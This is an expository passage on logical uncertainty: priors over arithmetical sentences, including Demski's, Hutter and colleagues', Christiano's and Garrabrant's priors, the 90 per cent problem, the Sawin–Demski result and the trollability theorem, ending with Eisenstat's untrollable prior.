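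These replies conflict. A reasoner who uses an approximation has a computable prior, and by Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability 0 to some sequence that a program could produce. Two approximations can give probability 0 to different sequences. The theorem then no longer applies, and reasoners who use them might disagree forever. Anyone who relies on approximation therefore loses the guarantee that the choice of computer won't matter in the end.

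For Demski's prior, the reply about convergence is doubtful even before the prior is approximated. In the example with A₁, A₂, A₃, …, one reasoner is certain that half of the sentences are true in the long run, and the other is certain that two thirds are. After learning a million of the truth values, they still give the next sentence probabilities of 1/2 and 2/3. The grammars in that example are artificially small, but Demski does not prove that the priors from any two full grammars converge. A coherent reasoner also has less to learn from than Solomonoff's reasoner, who receives an endless stream of digits. Theorems tell her nothing new, so she can learn about an independent sentence only by accepting further axioms.

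The reply about approximation is weaker in one way, because no computable prior over arithmetic is coherent, whereas a computable approximation to Solomonoff's prior can at least be coherent as a prior over sequences. It is stronger in another, because reasoners who use the same grammar and keep improving their approximations approach the same prior. They will eventually agree about any given sentence, to whatever accuracy they like, although they cannot calculate when.

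### Doubt that no instance can remove

Demski also acknowledges that the probability of a general claim need not approach 1 as a reasoner with his prior confirms more of its instances.

To see why, take PA as the axioms and let Q be a property that they do not otherwise constrain. Let G be "every number has Q", and let S be "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA, and Q holds of exactly the numbers below the smallest such number". If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem so is PA with S added, and S therefore has a positive prior. PA proves of each particular number that it does not encode such a proof, so S implies "0 has Q", "1 has Q" and so on, but it also implies that G is false.

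No finite number of instances can count against S. If G has a prior of 0.05 and S has a prior of 0.001, checking instances can never raise the probability of G above 0.05/0.051, or about 98%. The Gaifman condition would remove this doubt by giving S probability 0.

### A prior that can confirm general claims

Hutter and colleagues look for a prior that meets the Gaifman condition and can still learn. They use higher-order logic, which allows statements about every property as well as every number, so the induction axioms of arithmetic can be written as a single sentence. They want probabilities that agree with what the reasoner already knows, support consistent inference, reduce to ordinary deduction when they are all 0 or 1, allow updating on evidence, and lead to the truth in the limit. In particular, enough instances should be able to confirm a general claim.

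To meet these demands, they combine the Gaifman condition with one they name after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. A prior meets the Cournot condition if it gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some of what they call separating worlds. In a separating world, whenever two properties or functions differ, they differ on something that has a name, so if a general claim has exceptions, at least one of them has a name.

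Giving positive probability to every consistent sentence, as Demski does, can contradict the Gaifman condition. Suppose that a is the only name in the language. The sentence "a has F, but something lacks F" is consistent, since the thing that lacks F could be unnamed. But by the Gaifman condition, its probability equals that of "a has F, but a lacks F", which is 0.

With both conditions in place, confirmation is straightforward. Let G be "everything is F", and let Eₙ say that the first n named individuals are F. Since G implies Eₙ,

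P(G given Eₙ) = P(G)/P(Eₙ).

The Gaifman condition makes P(Eₙ) fall towards P(G) as n grows. The Cournot condition makes P(G) positive if G is true in some separating world, so P(G)/P(Eₙ) tends to 1. If P(G) is 0.01, for example, the reasoner is 99% sure of G once P(Eₙ) has fallen to about 0.0101. Hutter and colleagues also prove the converse, that a prior can confirm every general claim that is true in some separating world only if it meets both conditions.

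They build such a prior from a list of all sentences that are true in some separating world. For the ith sentence, they choose a separating world in which it is true and give that world a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add to 1. The prior of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen worlds in which it is true. Every sentence on the list has positive probability because it is true in its own world, and the Gaifman condition holds because all the chosen worlds are separating.

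The order of the list affects the prior even more directly than Demski's grammar does. If the first 99 sentences all imply A, then A has a prior of at least 0.99. Such sentences are easy to find, since "A", "A and A" and "A and A and A" all count. Listing sentences from short to long favours simple claims, but it makes the prior depend on notation again. Reasoners can also choose the worlds freely, so two reasoners with the same list can have different priors.

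Hutter and colleagues show that equal weights on all combinations of black and non-black ravens fail in the same way as equal weights on Carnap's worlds. They found no simple rule for weighting particular facts that would let a reasoner confirm all general claims. They conclude that a prior must take account of general claims even if one only wants to predict the colour of the next raven.

### What becomes of entropy

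Entropy still has a role, but it now measures distance from a chosen prior instead of evenness. The relative entropy of a distribution μ with respect to a prior ξ is

D = Σ μᵢ log(μᵢ/ξᵢ),

where the sum runs over exclusive possibilities. If ξ is uniform over N possibilities, D equals log N minus the entropy of μ, so minimising D is the same as maximising entropy. Hutter and colleagues say that one cannot define "as uninformative as possible" absolutely, only relative to a prior.

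When a reasoner has grounds for giving some sentences particular probabilities, she chooses the distribution that fits them and has the lowest relative entropy with respect to her prior. For example, suppose her prior gives A a probability of 0.5, and gives B a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false. The prior probability of B is then 0.55. If she learns that A should have probability 0.8, the method keeps the two conditional probabilities and raises the probability of B to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If she becomes certain of A, the method is the same as ordinary updating.

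This avoids the cases in which no distribution has the highest entropy. Given finitely many constraints that some coherent distribution satisfies, and a prior that gives positive probability to every consistent combination of the sentences involved, exactly one distribution has the lowest relative entropy. But the quality of the answer depends on the prior. To solve the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant looks for a prize behind one of three doors, Hutter and colleagues have to stipulate that the prior treats the doors alike and gives each a probability of 1/3. They have to add this indifference assumption themselves because the general construction does not provide the symmetry.

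### The price in computability

This prior has a severe drawback for arithmetic. The axioms are true in a separating world, so they have positive probability and the reasoner can update on them, which the coin-tossing prior did not allow. But once she updates on them, with the numerals as names, the Gaifman condition makes her certain of every arithmetical truth, including every truth about prime numbers, although she can still be uncertain about ravens.

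It also follows that no program can approach the prior, even in the limit. If one could, it could also approach the probabilities that result from updating on the axioms, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Demski's prior is limit computable because it allows worlds with unnamed numbers, but those worlds also keep it from fully confirming general claims.

Hutter and colleagues describe how a reasoning agent might use their prior, but call the agent fictitious because it would need operations that no program can carry out. They leave the search for good approximations as an open problem. The first 100 worlds on the list have more than 99% of the total weight, so checking whether a sentence is true in each of them would give its prior to within one percentage point, but no program can determine in general which sentences belong on the list.

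## Statistical evidence and entropy over sentences, 2013 to 2015

Evidence about mathematics often comes as a proportion. A reasoner may know that about one in 115 odd numbers near 10^100 is prime, and want to use that figure to judge how likely an untested one is to be prime. In December 2013 the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute held a workshop on priors for mathematical sentences. Hahn reports in a note on the workshop that Demski's prior mishandles such evidence.

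Hahn imagines a mathematician with finite memory who considers only a pool of sentences. The pool contains the negation of every sentence in it. As in Gaifman's theory of limited reasoning, the mathematician's probabilities have to respect only proofs whose sentences are all in the pool. The participants settled on four requirements for her prior.

1. A program can compute it from the pool, and can quickly approximate the effect of updating on a new axiom.
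2. As the pool grows to include every sentence, the probabilities approach coherent limits, whatever order she adds the sentences in.
3. A sentence that takes ℓ binary digits to write gets at least 2^−ℓ, unless coherence forces its probability to be 0.
4. If she learns that 90% of the sentences in a list are true, she gives each of them about 0.9, unless coherence demands something else.

Hahn judges that Demski's prior approaches coherent limits and respects the minimum for short sentences. It would be hard to compute quickly and even harder to update. The computer scientist Paul Christiano noticed that it also seems to fail the requirement about proportions.

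### The 90 per cent problem

Let Q be a predicate that appears in no axiom, so that Q(1), Q(2) and so on are logically unrelated. If Q(n) and its negation are equally long, Demski's process is as likely to keep one as the other, so Q(n) has probability 1/2.

Now let X be the claim that exactly 90% of the sentences from Q(1) to Q(10^100) are true, and add X to the axioms. Exactly 10^99 of the sentences must then be false. The process in effect tosses a fair coin for each sentence, so it reaches 10^99 false ones after about 2 × 10^99 tosses, and the remaining sentences, about 8 × 10^99 of them, must all be true.

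This would do no harm if the process reached the instances in a random order. Each would have a 20% chance of being settled by a coin flip, and so a 10% chance of being false. But the process tends to reach short sentences first. Q(1) is almost certain to be settled by a coin flip, so its probability stays near 1/2. The same is true of Q(c), where c is the last 100 digits of the integer part of 7^7^7^7 × π. The number c has no connection with Q, but because its description is short, the reasoner considers it five times as likely as the average number to be an exception.

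A version with ten instances, exactly nine of them true, shows the effect of the order. The process tosses a coin for each instance in turn until one comes out false, and the rest must then be true.

| Place in the order of drawing | Probability that the instance is true |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 |
| 2nd | 3/4 |
| 3rd | 7/8 |
| 9th | 511/512 |
| 10th | 511/512 |

The average over all ten places is 9/10, but an instance that always comes first gets 1/2.

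One reader of the note objected that this calculation adds X to the axioms, when the requirement is about updating on X. Before the reasoner learns X, every combination of truth values for the instances is equally probable. Updating discards the combinations with the wrong proportion and leaves the others equally probable, so by symmetry each instance gets 0.9. For Demski's prior, adding an axiom generally gives different results from updating on it, as Demski explains in *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1*.

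However, X is itself a sentence that the process can draw. Hahn replied with a small example, in which q is the sentence "exactly one of A, B and C is true". If the process draws A first, then q, then B and C, it tosses one coin for A and another for q. Among the runs in which it keeps q, A is true in half, and either B or C is true in the other half. Updating on q therefore gives A a probability of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each, although q is symmetric in A, B and C.

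With 10^100 instances this effect is overwhelming. The probability that X comes out true because fair coins happened to land that way 90% of the time has more than 10^99 zeros after the decimal point. The process could also make X true by drawing it before most of the instances, and even if X takes 1,000 binary digits to write, the probability of drawing it first has only about 300 zeros. So when the reasoner updates on X, nearly all the remaining probability belongs to runs in which the process drew X early, or drew something that implies it. If it drew X itself, X then limited the later draws exactly as an axiom would.

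### Being told a proportion and seeing a sample

The objector's calculation is right for a prior that gives equal weight to every combination of truth values. That prior meets the requirement about proportions, but the reasoner has to be told the proportion. As with equal weights on Carnap's worlds, she learns nothing from a sample about the instances she hasn't checked. If she checks the first million instances and finds that 900,000 are true, she still gives the next one probability 1/2.

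Demski's prior does better than equal weights when the sample follows a pattern. Suppose Q holds of exactly the numbers not divisible by 10, and a sentence saying so takes 60 binary digits. That sentence has a prior of at least 2^−60, so the joint probability of all her observations can never fall below 2^−60. Every time she gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 or less, that joint probability at least halves. This can happen at most 60 times, however many instances she checks, whereas with equal weights it happens every time.

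Carnap's preferred weighting passes both tests if the sample has no pattern. It treats the instances alike, so each has probability 0.9 given X, and after a sample with 900,000 true instances out of a million, the rule of succession gives the next one a probability of about 0.9. But the weighting depends only on how many instances are true, so a reasoner who uses it would never discover that the exceptions are the multiples of 10.

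In the discussion of the note, one participant suggested drawing sentences uniformly from the finite pool instead of favouring short ones. The instances would then come up in random order, and each would get a probability of about 0.9. Another participant replied that this gives up the preference for simple theories, which was the point of the prior.

### The defence of Demski's prior

Demski was not convinced that his prior had the problem. Hahn's calculation covers runs in which the process draws X and then settles the instances by coin tosses, but X can also follow from a simple rule, such as "Q holds of exactly the numbers not divisible by 10." Demski expected theories of that kind to be much more probable than the ones Hahn had considered.

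This is a good reply to the problem as Hahn states it. Stating a proportion in the basic language of arithmetic takes many more symbols than stating a rule about last digits, so the process is far more likely to draw the rule. There are ten such rules, one for each possible last digit of the exceptions, and for any c, nine of the ten make Q(c) true. If the ten were about equally probable and outweighed everything else, Q(c) would have a probability of about 0.9.

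The critics then changed the example to a reasoner who has observed a very long sequence in which 90% of the instances are true and the exceptions follow no rule that anyone could describe briefly. She should expect about 90% of the next 10^100 instances to be true. Would she give each of them a probability of 0.9, or would she give those with short descriptions a probability closer to 1/2?

The other side answered that such a sequence would favour theories that define Q in terms of further predicates and leave those predicates unconstrained. If Q(n) is true exactly when F(n) or G(n) is, then three of the four combinations make Q(n) true, which suggests a probability of 0.75. With five predicates one can get 29/32, or about 0.906. The other side conceded that the probabilities of instances with short descriptions might still end up closer to 1/2. For example, suppose the process has accepted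 the theory with F and G, and is equally likely to draw Q(c), F(c), G(c) or any of their negations. One time in three it draws Q(c) or its negation first, and Q(c) is true with probability 1/2. Otherwise it starts with F(c), G(c) or one of their negations, and Q(c) is true with probability 3/4. The overall probability of Q(c) is therefore 2/3 rather than 3/4.

One participant in the workshop distinguished "generalization" from "specialization". Generalization is learning from examples that a rule holds, or that 90% of a list is true, and specialization is applying that knowledge to one member of the list. He thought the existing proposals could generalize, but that specializing was surprisingly subtle. Specializing becomes harder when a sentence belongs to two lists with different proportions, for example when a number is both a typical odd number of its size and a typical number of the form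 2^p − 1.

### An entropy summed over sentences

Hahn lists several ideas for a better prior and says that none is a complete proposal. The one Hahn found most promising for the 90 per cent problem is to change what the reasoner learns. She would learn that an instance drawn at random, with short ones more likely to be drawn, is true with probability 0.9, rather than that 90% of the instances are true. Making half of the short instances false would then contradict what she knows. But the language cannot express the drawing probabilities, so one would have to add symbols for them and extend the rules of coherence to cover those symbols.

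Another idea, which Hahn thought less promising, uses compression. The truth values of 1,000 random sentences, 90% of them true, contain only about 469 bits of information, so a shorter list of sentences could in principle settle them all. If the process drew sentences in groups, or favoured those that express a lot, it might produce such lists by itself.

Christiano's suggestion was to maximise a kind of entropy. Ordinary entropy is a sum over possible worlds, but his is a sum over the sentences in the pool:

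E = −Σ μ(s) P(s) log P(s),

where μ(s) is 2^−ℓ for a sentence s of ℓ binary digits. The prior is the coherent P with the highest E. (Hahn's note leaves out the minus sign. Without it, the best score would go to a reasoner who was certain about every sentence.)

The method is attractive because it can require less computation. With 100 sentences and their negations, it has 200 unknown probabilities, and coherence on the pool links them by simple equations. Ordinary entropy may need a separate probability for each of the 2^100 combinations of truth values.

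The price is that the prior now depends on how often the pool repeats itself. Suppose that exactly one of A, B and C is true, that the pool contains these sentences and their negations, and that all have equal weight. By symmetry each of the three gets 1/3. Now add "B or C" and its negation, also with equal weight. Since "B or C" is equivalent to "not A", this adds no new possibility, but the question whether A is true now counts twice in the sum. Let a be the probability of A, so that B and C each get (1 − a)/2. At the maximum,

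2 ln((1 − a)/a) = ln((1 + a)/(1 − a)),

which is the same as (1 − a)^3 = a^2(1 + a). The solution is about 0.397.

| Sentences in the pool, besides negations | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A, B, C and "B or C" | 0.397 | 0.302 | 0.302 |
| A, B, C and nine restatements of "not A" | 0.474 | 0.263 | 0.263 |

More restatements push the probability of A towards 1/2, but never past it. Unlike Christiano's entropy, ordinary entropy gives 1/3 in every row, because it counts worlds and restating a sentence creates no new ones. Its answer changes only when someone describes a possibility in finer detail.

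Weighting sentences by length reduces the effect. If "B or C" is five binary digits longer than A, it has 1/32 of the weight, and A's probability is only about 0.337. But anyone can introduce a short symbol for "B or C" and bring A's probability back to 0.397.

This entropy also fails to solve the 90 per cent problem, at least if the sum includes only the instances and their negations. Take ten instances of which exactly nine are true, where one is three binary digits shorter than the others and so has eight times the weight. Uncertainty about the short instance contributes most to the sum, so maximizing the entropy keeps its probability close to 1/2, at about 0.58, and gives the other nine about 0.935 each.

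### Preparing for the worst case

In 2014, Scott Garrabrant, later first author on *Logical Induction*, wrote up a closely related prior that he had derived in a different way. The score of an assignment P in a completion M is the sum of μ(s) log₂ P(s) over the sentences true in M, plus the sum of μ(s) log₂(1 − P(s)) over the sentences false in M. The weights μ(s) add up to 1, so assigning 1/2 to every sentence scores −1 in every completion. Garrabrant's prior is the assignment whose lowest score over all completions is as high as possible.

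Garrabrant proved that exactly one assignment has the best worst-case score and that it is coherent, although he did not require coherence. An incoherent assignment cannot have the best worst-case score because it can always be improved. If P(A) differs from P(A and B) + P(A and not B), a reasoner can adjust the three numbers to raise her score by the same amount in every completion. Garrabrant also proposed measuring an assignment's incoherence by the largest improvement available in all completions at once, which could be useful for programs that can only approach coherence.

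For a finite pool, Garrabrant's prior and Christiano's are the same, for much the same reason that ordinary maximum entropy minimises the worst-case loss. In the example with "B or C", the equation for a is also the condition under which the score is the same whichever of A, B and C is true. With the same weights, Demski's process gives A a probability of 3/8, so his prior differs from theirs.

Garrabrant hoped to compute the prior by starting with 1/2 for every sentence and running a program that proves theorems of the form "exactly one of these sentences is true". Whenever the probabilities in such a list do not add up to 1, the reasoner multiplies the odds of each sentence by 2^(x/μ(s)), where μ(s) is the sentence's weight and x is chosen to make the total 1. Sentences with little weight therefore move furthest. In the example, the list of A, B and C lowers the probability of A from 1/2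 to 1/3, the list of A and "B or C" then raises it, and repeating these shifts brings it to 0.397. *Worst Case Bayes: Open Problems* reports that nobody had shown that these shifts converge in general, or that any other program can approach the prior. Nor had anyone proved that the prior has the same score in every completion. Garrabrant believed that the answers to these questions were favourable, but could not rule out that the shifts keep moving the inconsistency into ever more complicated sentences.

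He gave up the prior because of a different fault, described in *The Two-Update Problem: Monotonicity*. Since "A and B" implies "A or B", adding "A or B" to the axioms should never make "A and B" less probable. Suppose that A and B are unrelated and have 100 times the weight of conjunctions such as "A and B" and "A and not B", and that other sentences have hardly any weight. Without axioms, A and B get 1/2 each and "A and B" gets 1/4. With "A or B" as an axiom, coherence requires

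P(A) + P(B) = 1 + P(A and B).

The heavy weights keep the probabilities of A and B close to 1/2, so the probability of "A and B" falls from 0.25 to about 0.02. Giving the three remaining combinations equal probability would instead raise it to 1/3.

Demski's prior cannot go wrong in this way. Any series of draws that leads the process to keep "A and B" also leads it to keep "A or B", so starting with "A or B" as an axiom would not change the result. The axiom can affect only the other series, so it can raise the probability of "A and B" but not lower it. Garrabrant came to regard his own prior as inferior to both Demski's and a modified version of Demski's that he and Demski developed with Fallenstein.

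### Drawing programs instead of sentences

The modified prior draws random programs that print lists of sentences, and accepts or discards each list as a whole. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes that even PA therefore has positive probability. At stage t, the approximation generates 2^t programs by coin tosses, runs each for 2^t steps, and then checks their lists for contradictions.

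These approximations are uniformly coherent, a property that *The Modified Demski Prior Is Uniformly Coherent* credits mainly to Fallenstein. For each number t, take the sentences "program t stops and outputs 0", "program t stops and outputs something else" and "program t never stops". Exactly one is true, but no program can work out which in every case. Uniform coherence requires the probabilities assigned at stage t to the three sentences about program t to add up to 1 in the limit as t grows, even though the sentences change at each stage and the approximation has little time to process any of them.

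The proof considers a program that prints "exactly one of these three is true" for every t. All of its output is provable, so it can conflict only with lists that already contain a hidden contradiction, and the search finds those contradictions at late enough stages. The chance that the approximation has drawn and accepted the program therefore tends to 1. Once it has, it respects the connection between the three sentences without deriving it separately for each t.

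Demski later argued that the modified prior, although its probabilities add up correctly, probably cannot learn the bias of a coin. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time with no other pattern, and let H(n) be the sentence that toss n lands heads, where the predicate H appears in no axiom. After seeing enough tosses, the reasoner should assign a probability near 0.3 to heads on the next one.

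Demski simplifies the argument by considering only the first program drawn, and only programs that print nothing except verdicts on particular tosses. Some of these print a verdict on every toss. A single wrong verdict eliminates a program, so this group loses a fixed proportion of its weight, on average, with each toss. Even if its members guess heads exactly 30% of the time, those that survive 1,000 tosses predict well but hold less than 1 part in 10^260 of the group's original weight.

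Other programs make no predictions at first. One kind skips the first 1,000 tosses and then does whatever a randomly drawn program would do. Specifying the number 1,000 takes few binary digits, perhaps 20 in a suitable code, so these programs have a weight of roughly one in a million. No observation has tested them, and they include bad predictors in the same proportions as at the beginning. Yet in the forecast of toss 1,001 they have vastly more weight than the programs that have been right 1,000 times. At toss 2,001 the same happens with a new group, which has skipped the first 2,000. As the tosses continue, the weight of each new group shrinks more slowly than any computable probability distribution, while the weight of the tested programs shrinks exponentially.

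Solomonoff's prior avoids this problem because its programs must print their digits in order. A program that predicts toss 1,001 must also predict the first 1,000, so no program can dominate the predictions without being tested on the earlier tosses. Demski's priors drop that restriction, and the problem arises because sentences can be skipped.

Demski called this a proof sketch with a gap. Considering only the first program drawn makes little difference, since later programs come from the same distribution and fill in only what the first left open. Allowing programs to print other sentences makes the argument longer but does not change it. The gap is that Demski could not show that the prior isn't rescued by programs that predict some of the earlier tosses and skip the rest, though he thought a rescue very unlikely. A group of programs can learn only by making predictions that eliminate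 its bad members, and the group loses weight with every prediction, while programs that make no predictions keep theirs.

He expected a similar argument to apply to his original prior. If it does, it also undermines the defence against the 90 per cent problem, which relied on a long random-looking sample to favour theories with roughly the right proportion. The reasoner would have trouble learning the proportion at all, before any question arose of applying it to Q(c). (The Benford test, which Garrabrant proposed in 2014, makes a related demand about calculations whose results look random.)

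## Learning from proofs, 2013 to 2018

No computable prior over arithmetic is coherent, but a reasoner who starts with an incoherent prior could correct it as she finds proofs. Suppose her probabilities respect "and", "or" and "not", which a program can check with truth tables, and she conditions on each theorem she proves. This repairs her prior only if her probabilities converge to sensible values as the proofs accumulate.

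### Certainty about the simplest general claims

Choosing what a reasoner should end up believing is already difficult. The Gaifman condition makes her certain of every arithmetical truth, which no program can approach. Demski's prior is limit computable, but it can leave her doubting a true general claim however many instances she sees confirmed. One compromise is to require certainty only about true general claims of the simplest kind.

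Logicians classify arithmetical sentences by their quantifiers, and Mercier and colleagues do the same when they measure the complexity of a prior. A Π1 sentence has the form "every number x has F", where a program can check whether any particular number has F. "Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" is a Π1 sentence, and so is "PA is consistent". A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that x stands in R to y", where a program can check R for any particular pair. Goodstein's theorem is a Π2 sentence because it says that for every starting number there is a step at which the sequence reaches zero. A single counterexample refutes a Π1 sentence, but calculation alone may never refute a false Π2 sentence, because a search that has not found a suitable y might have stopped too soon.

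PA proves every instance of a true Π1 sentence, so a coherent reasoner is already certain of all the instances. If seeing more instances should bring her closer to certainty about the sentence itself, then in the limit she should give it probability 1. She would then become certain that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, and could go on to accept stronger axioms. If a program produces her estimates, then "From stage 1,000 onwards, my estimate for A is always above 0.3" is also a Π1 sentence, so she would be certain of it if it were true.

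Will Sawin, then at Princeton, and Demski showed in July 2013 that this modest requirement has a bad consequence. According to the abstract in *New report*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a reasoner who converges to certainty on true Π1 sentences, and whose beliefs have some plausible coherence properties, must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences. Sawin and Demski found the result at a MIRI workshop, and MIRI released their report in 2014.

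The following assumptions are enough.

- A program produces estimates P₁(A), P₂(A), P₃(A), … for each sentence A, and these converge to P(A).
- P is coherent relative to PA.
- P(A) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence A.

The proof uses a sentence about its own probability. The method that gives Tarski's sentence L also gives a sentence A that PA proves equivalent to "for every n there is a t greater than n such that Pₜ(A) is below 0.01". A is therefore true exactly when infinitely many of the estimates for A are below 1%. A is a Π2 sentence because a program can calculate each estimate.

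Suppose A is false. Then from some stage n onwards, every estimate for A is at least 0.01, so P(A) is at least 0.01. The sentence "from stage n onwards, every estimate for A is at least 0.01" is then a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1. It implies "not A", so P(not A) = 1 and P(A) = 0, which contradicts P(A) being at least 0.01.

A is therefore true, and its estimates fall below 0.01 infinitely often. Since they converge, P(A) is at most 0.01. The same argument works for any other positive number in place of 0.01. Replacing the fixed number with 1/n, so that the estimates have to fall below 1/n at some stage after n, gives a true sentence with probability 0, and no later update can raise that probability.

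The mistake about this contrived sentence extends to others, because every true sentence that implies A is at least as improbable as A, regardless of its other content. The theorem also does not limit the errors to sentences about the reasoner's own estimates. Demski thought that some of the errors might be tolerable but worried that there could be many more.

The theorem resembles Gaifman and Snir's trade-off between dogmatism and complexity, but it is about a different kind of probability. It does not apply to Gaifman and Snir's priors that are certain of every arithmetical truth, because no program can produce estimates that converge to them, and the proof needs such estimates. A program can calculate the estimates for Sawin and Demski's reasoner, but the reasoner has false beliefs as a result.

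Dropping part of the coherence requirement would make the result less severe. The betting argument for coherence assumes that every bet is eventually settled, but nobody may ever be able to settle a bet on a Π2 sentence. One suggestion at the workshop was to build random theories from Π1 sentences only. Such a theory may leave a more complicated sentence A undecided, so the probabilities of A and "not A" can add up to less than 1. The reasoner could then fail to believe a true Π2 sentence without believing its negation. But she would also have no opinion on many of the sentences for which she wanted a prior.

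### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Demski showed that if a reasoner instead updates on theorems as they arrive, with no requirements on the limit, her probabilities need not converge. Someone who chooses which theorems to show her can make her nearly certain of a sentence or of its negation, and can reverse her opinion as often as he likes, without telling her anything false.

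The simplest version of the theorem is mainly due to Garrabrant. It assumes that a program can calculate the reasoner's probabilities as exact fractions, that they respect "and", "or" and "not", and that no theorem of PA starts with probability 0. Let A be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Then there is a theorem B such that

P(B given A) ≤ 1/2.

To see why, suppose that every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given A. Every refutable sentence would then have a probability below 1/2 given A, because its negation is a theorem. A program could tell theorems from refutable sentences by checking which side of 1/2 each one is on, and it would always stop. Theorems and refutable sentences are recursively inseparable, so there is no such program. (If the program can only approximate the probabilities, the argument still gives a theorem whose probability is below 0.51, or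 below any other number greater than 1/2.)

The adversary can find B by listing the theorems of PA and calculating the reasoner's probability for each, given A, until one is low enough. He then shows her a proof of "A implies B". This is a theorem, because B is. She rules out the case in which A is true and B is false, and keeps every case in which A is false. Her new odds for A are

P(A and B)/P(not A) = P(B given A) × P(A)/P(not A),

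which is at most half the old odds.

If she starts with even odds on A and gives B a probability of exactly 1/2 given A, P(A) falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Her updated probabilities meet the same conditions as the original ones, so the adversary can find another theorem that lowers P(A) again. After ten such theorems, the odds of A are at most 1 to 1,024.

Manfred's robot lowered its odds for a general claim to the same level after proving that the claim implies ten of its instances. One could blame the uniform prior for that drop, since it treats sentences as unrelated until a proof connects them. But Garrabrant's argument applies to every computable prior that meets the conditions, including priors that favour simple theories.

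The adversary can raise the odds of A by applying the same trick to "not A". Some theorem C has a probability of at most 1/2 given "not A", so a proof of "not A implies C" at least doubles the odds of A. If each proof exactly doubles the odds, ten proofs bring them from 1:1,024 back to even, and ten more bring them to 1,024:1.

Learning that a claim has surprising consequences is often a good reason to doubt it. Demski's example is the Banach-Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice in set theory implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Someone who finds this hard to believe may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. The adversary exploits the same reasoning, but he picks consequences that are theorems and doesn't tell the reasoner that they are. If he then proved B to her, the combined effect would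 be the same as learning B alone, so a reasoner who considered A and B unrelated would return to her original odds for A.

Someone who chooses which proofs a reasoner sees can keep her probabilities swinging even if she eventually learns every theorem. Between ordinary theorems, he shows her enough theorems of his own choosing to push a sentence's probability down and then up again, going further each time. Demski shows that some sentences always remain in doubt and can therefore be manipulated this way. If every sentence's probability eventually reached 0 or 1, an algorithm could separate theorems from refutable sentences by waiting to see which value each reached, and no algorithm can do this for every sentence.

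Convergence theorems like Gaifman and Snir's do not protect her, because they allow exceptions to which her prior gives probability 0. By Jockusch and Soare's theorem, the actual truth values of mathematical sentences form one of those exceptions for any computable prior. In the example, when her odds for A are 1 to 1,024, ten theorems bring them back to even, but she gives a probability of only 2/1025 that all ten are true. Each such swing requires her to accept a combination of facts that she considered very unlikely. Demski mentions a related result, which he had heard described as "all mathematicians go to Bayesian hell". A reasoner who predicts mathematics with a computable prior has unbounded total loss, measured by −log p as in Williamson's worst-case argument.

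The adversary can use the trick on any sentence she has not yet settled, including one she will later prove. If A is a theorem with a long proof, he can make her almost certain that A is false until she finds the proof. The trick therefore matters even if we ignore independent sentences because no proof will ever show her to be wrong about them.

Demski worried less about adversaries than about reasoners who mislead themselves. A program that searches for proofs finds some kinds of theorem faster than others, and an unlucky order could have the same effect as a malicious one. One reader suggested that a search which always found a theorem of the form "not A implies C" right after one of the form "A implies B" would keep the odds within a range, though they might never converge. The reader asked what conditions on the search would guarantee this, but the discussion did not produce an answer.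 Demski hoped for a prior that only someone with more computing power than the reasoner could mislead, but doubted that one existed.

### Updating on provability

Demski's version of the theorem has the reasoner update on "B is provable" instead of on B, because he thought she should respond to a proof in the way her earlier self would have wanted. Before searching for a proof, she can plan what to do if she finds one, and a Bayesian update carries out that plan. If she responded differently, her earlier self would have had a reason to change how she reasons.

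Her probabilities now obey a logic of provability that a program can check. In this logic, anything provable is true, though PA cannot prove this about its own proofs in general. The adversary now targets the sentence "A is not refutable" instead of A, and again chooses a theorem B. Given that A is not refutable, she considers it at most 50% likely that B is not refutable. Learning that "A implies B" is provable at least halves the odds that A is not refutable. Since A implies that A is not refutable, the probability of A has to fall too.

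The change narrows the range of sentences he can manipulate. He can lower her probability for A in this way only if she is unsure whether A is refutable, and raise it only if she is unsure whether A is provable. But he can still do both with some sentences, so her probabilities can still fail to converge. Demski found this concerning but did not think it ruled out the approach. A reasoner might accept being easier to mislead if updating in this way led to better decisions overall.

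### Asking who chose the theorems

A colleague at MIRI objected that the reasoner ignores where her information comes from. If someone draws 20 balls at random from a pit full of red and blue balls and all are red, the pit probably contains mostly red balls. If he picks out red ones on purpose, the 20 balls show little more than that the pit contains at least 20 red balls.

The same applies to proofs. The adversary can find a theorem B that seems unlikely given A, whether or not A is true. If the reasoner knows he is looking for such theorems, his finding one is no evidence against A. She should update on his choice to show her the theorem as well as on the theorem itself.

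This is the right response to a known adversary, but it is hard to turn into a general method. She has to assign probabilities to the ways the adversary might choose theorems. His choices depend on her probabilities, which depend on what she expects him to choose. If the theorems come from her own search, she needs a model of the search instead. As of 2016, Demski had not found a good way to build such models.

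### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat, a researcher at MIRI, found a way to do it with a very simple model. Demski published the result in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, working largely from Eisenstat's notes. The prior is Demski's 2012 construction with a weaker test for contradictions. It draws sentences at random and keeps a list of the consistent ones. Each sentence has a fixed positive probability μ of being drawn, and these probabilities add up to 1.

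The process requires only propositional consistency, meaning that a truth table for "and", "or" and "not" must show no contradiction. If the list contains "A and B", the process discards "not A". If the list contains B, the process can still add A even when PA proves that B implies "not A", provided that propositional logic alone does not establish the implication.

Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list as the order in which the reasoner will learn things. When the fifth theorem she sees is T, she updates on "the fifth sentence on the list is T", not just on "T is on the list somewhere". The runs of the process consistent with this update begin with exactly the five sentences she has seen and continue with random draws. Updating on T is therefore the same as adding it to the list as an axiom and letting the process continue, whereas with Demski's original prior, adding an axiom and updating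 on it generally give different results.

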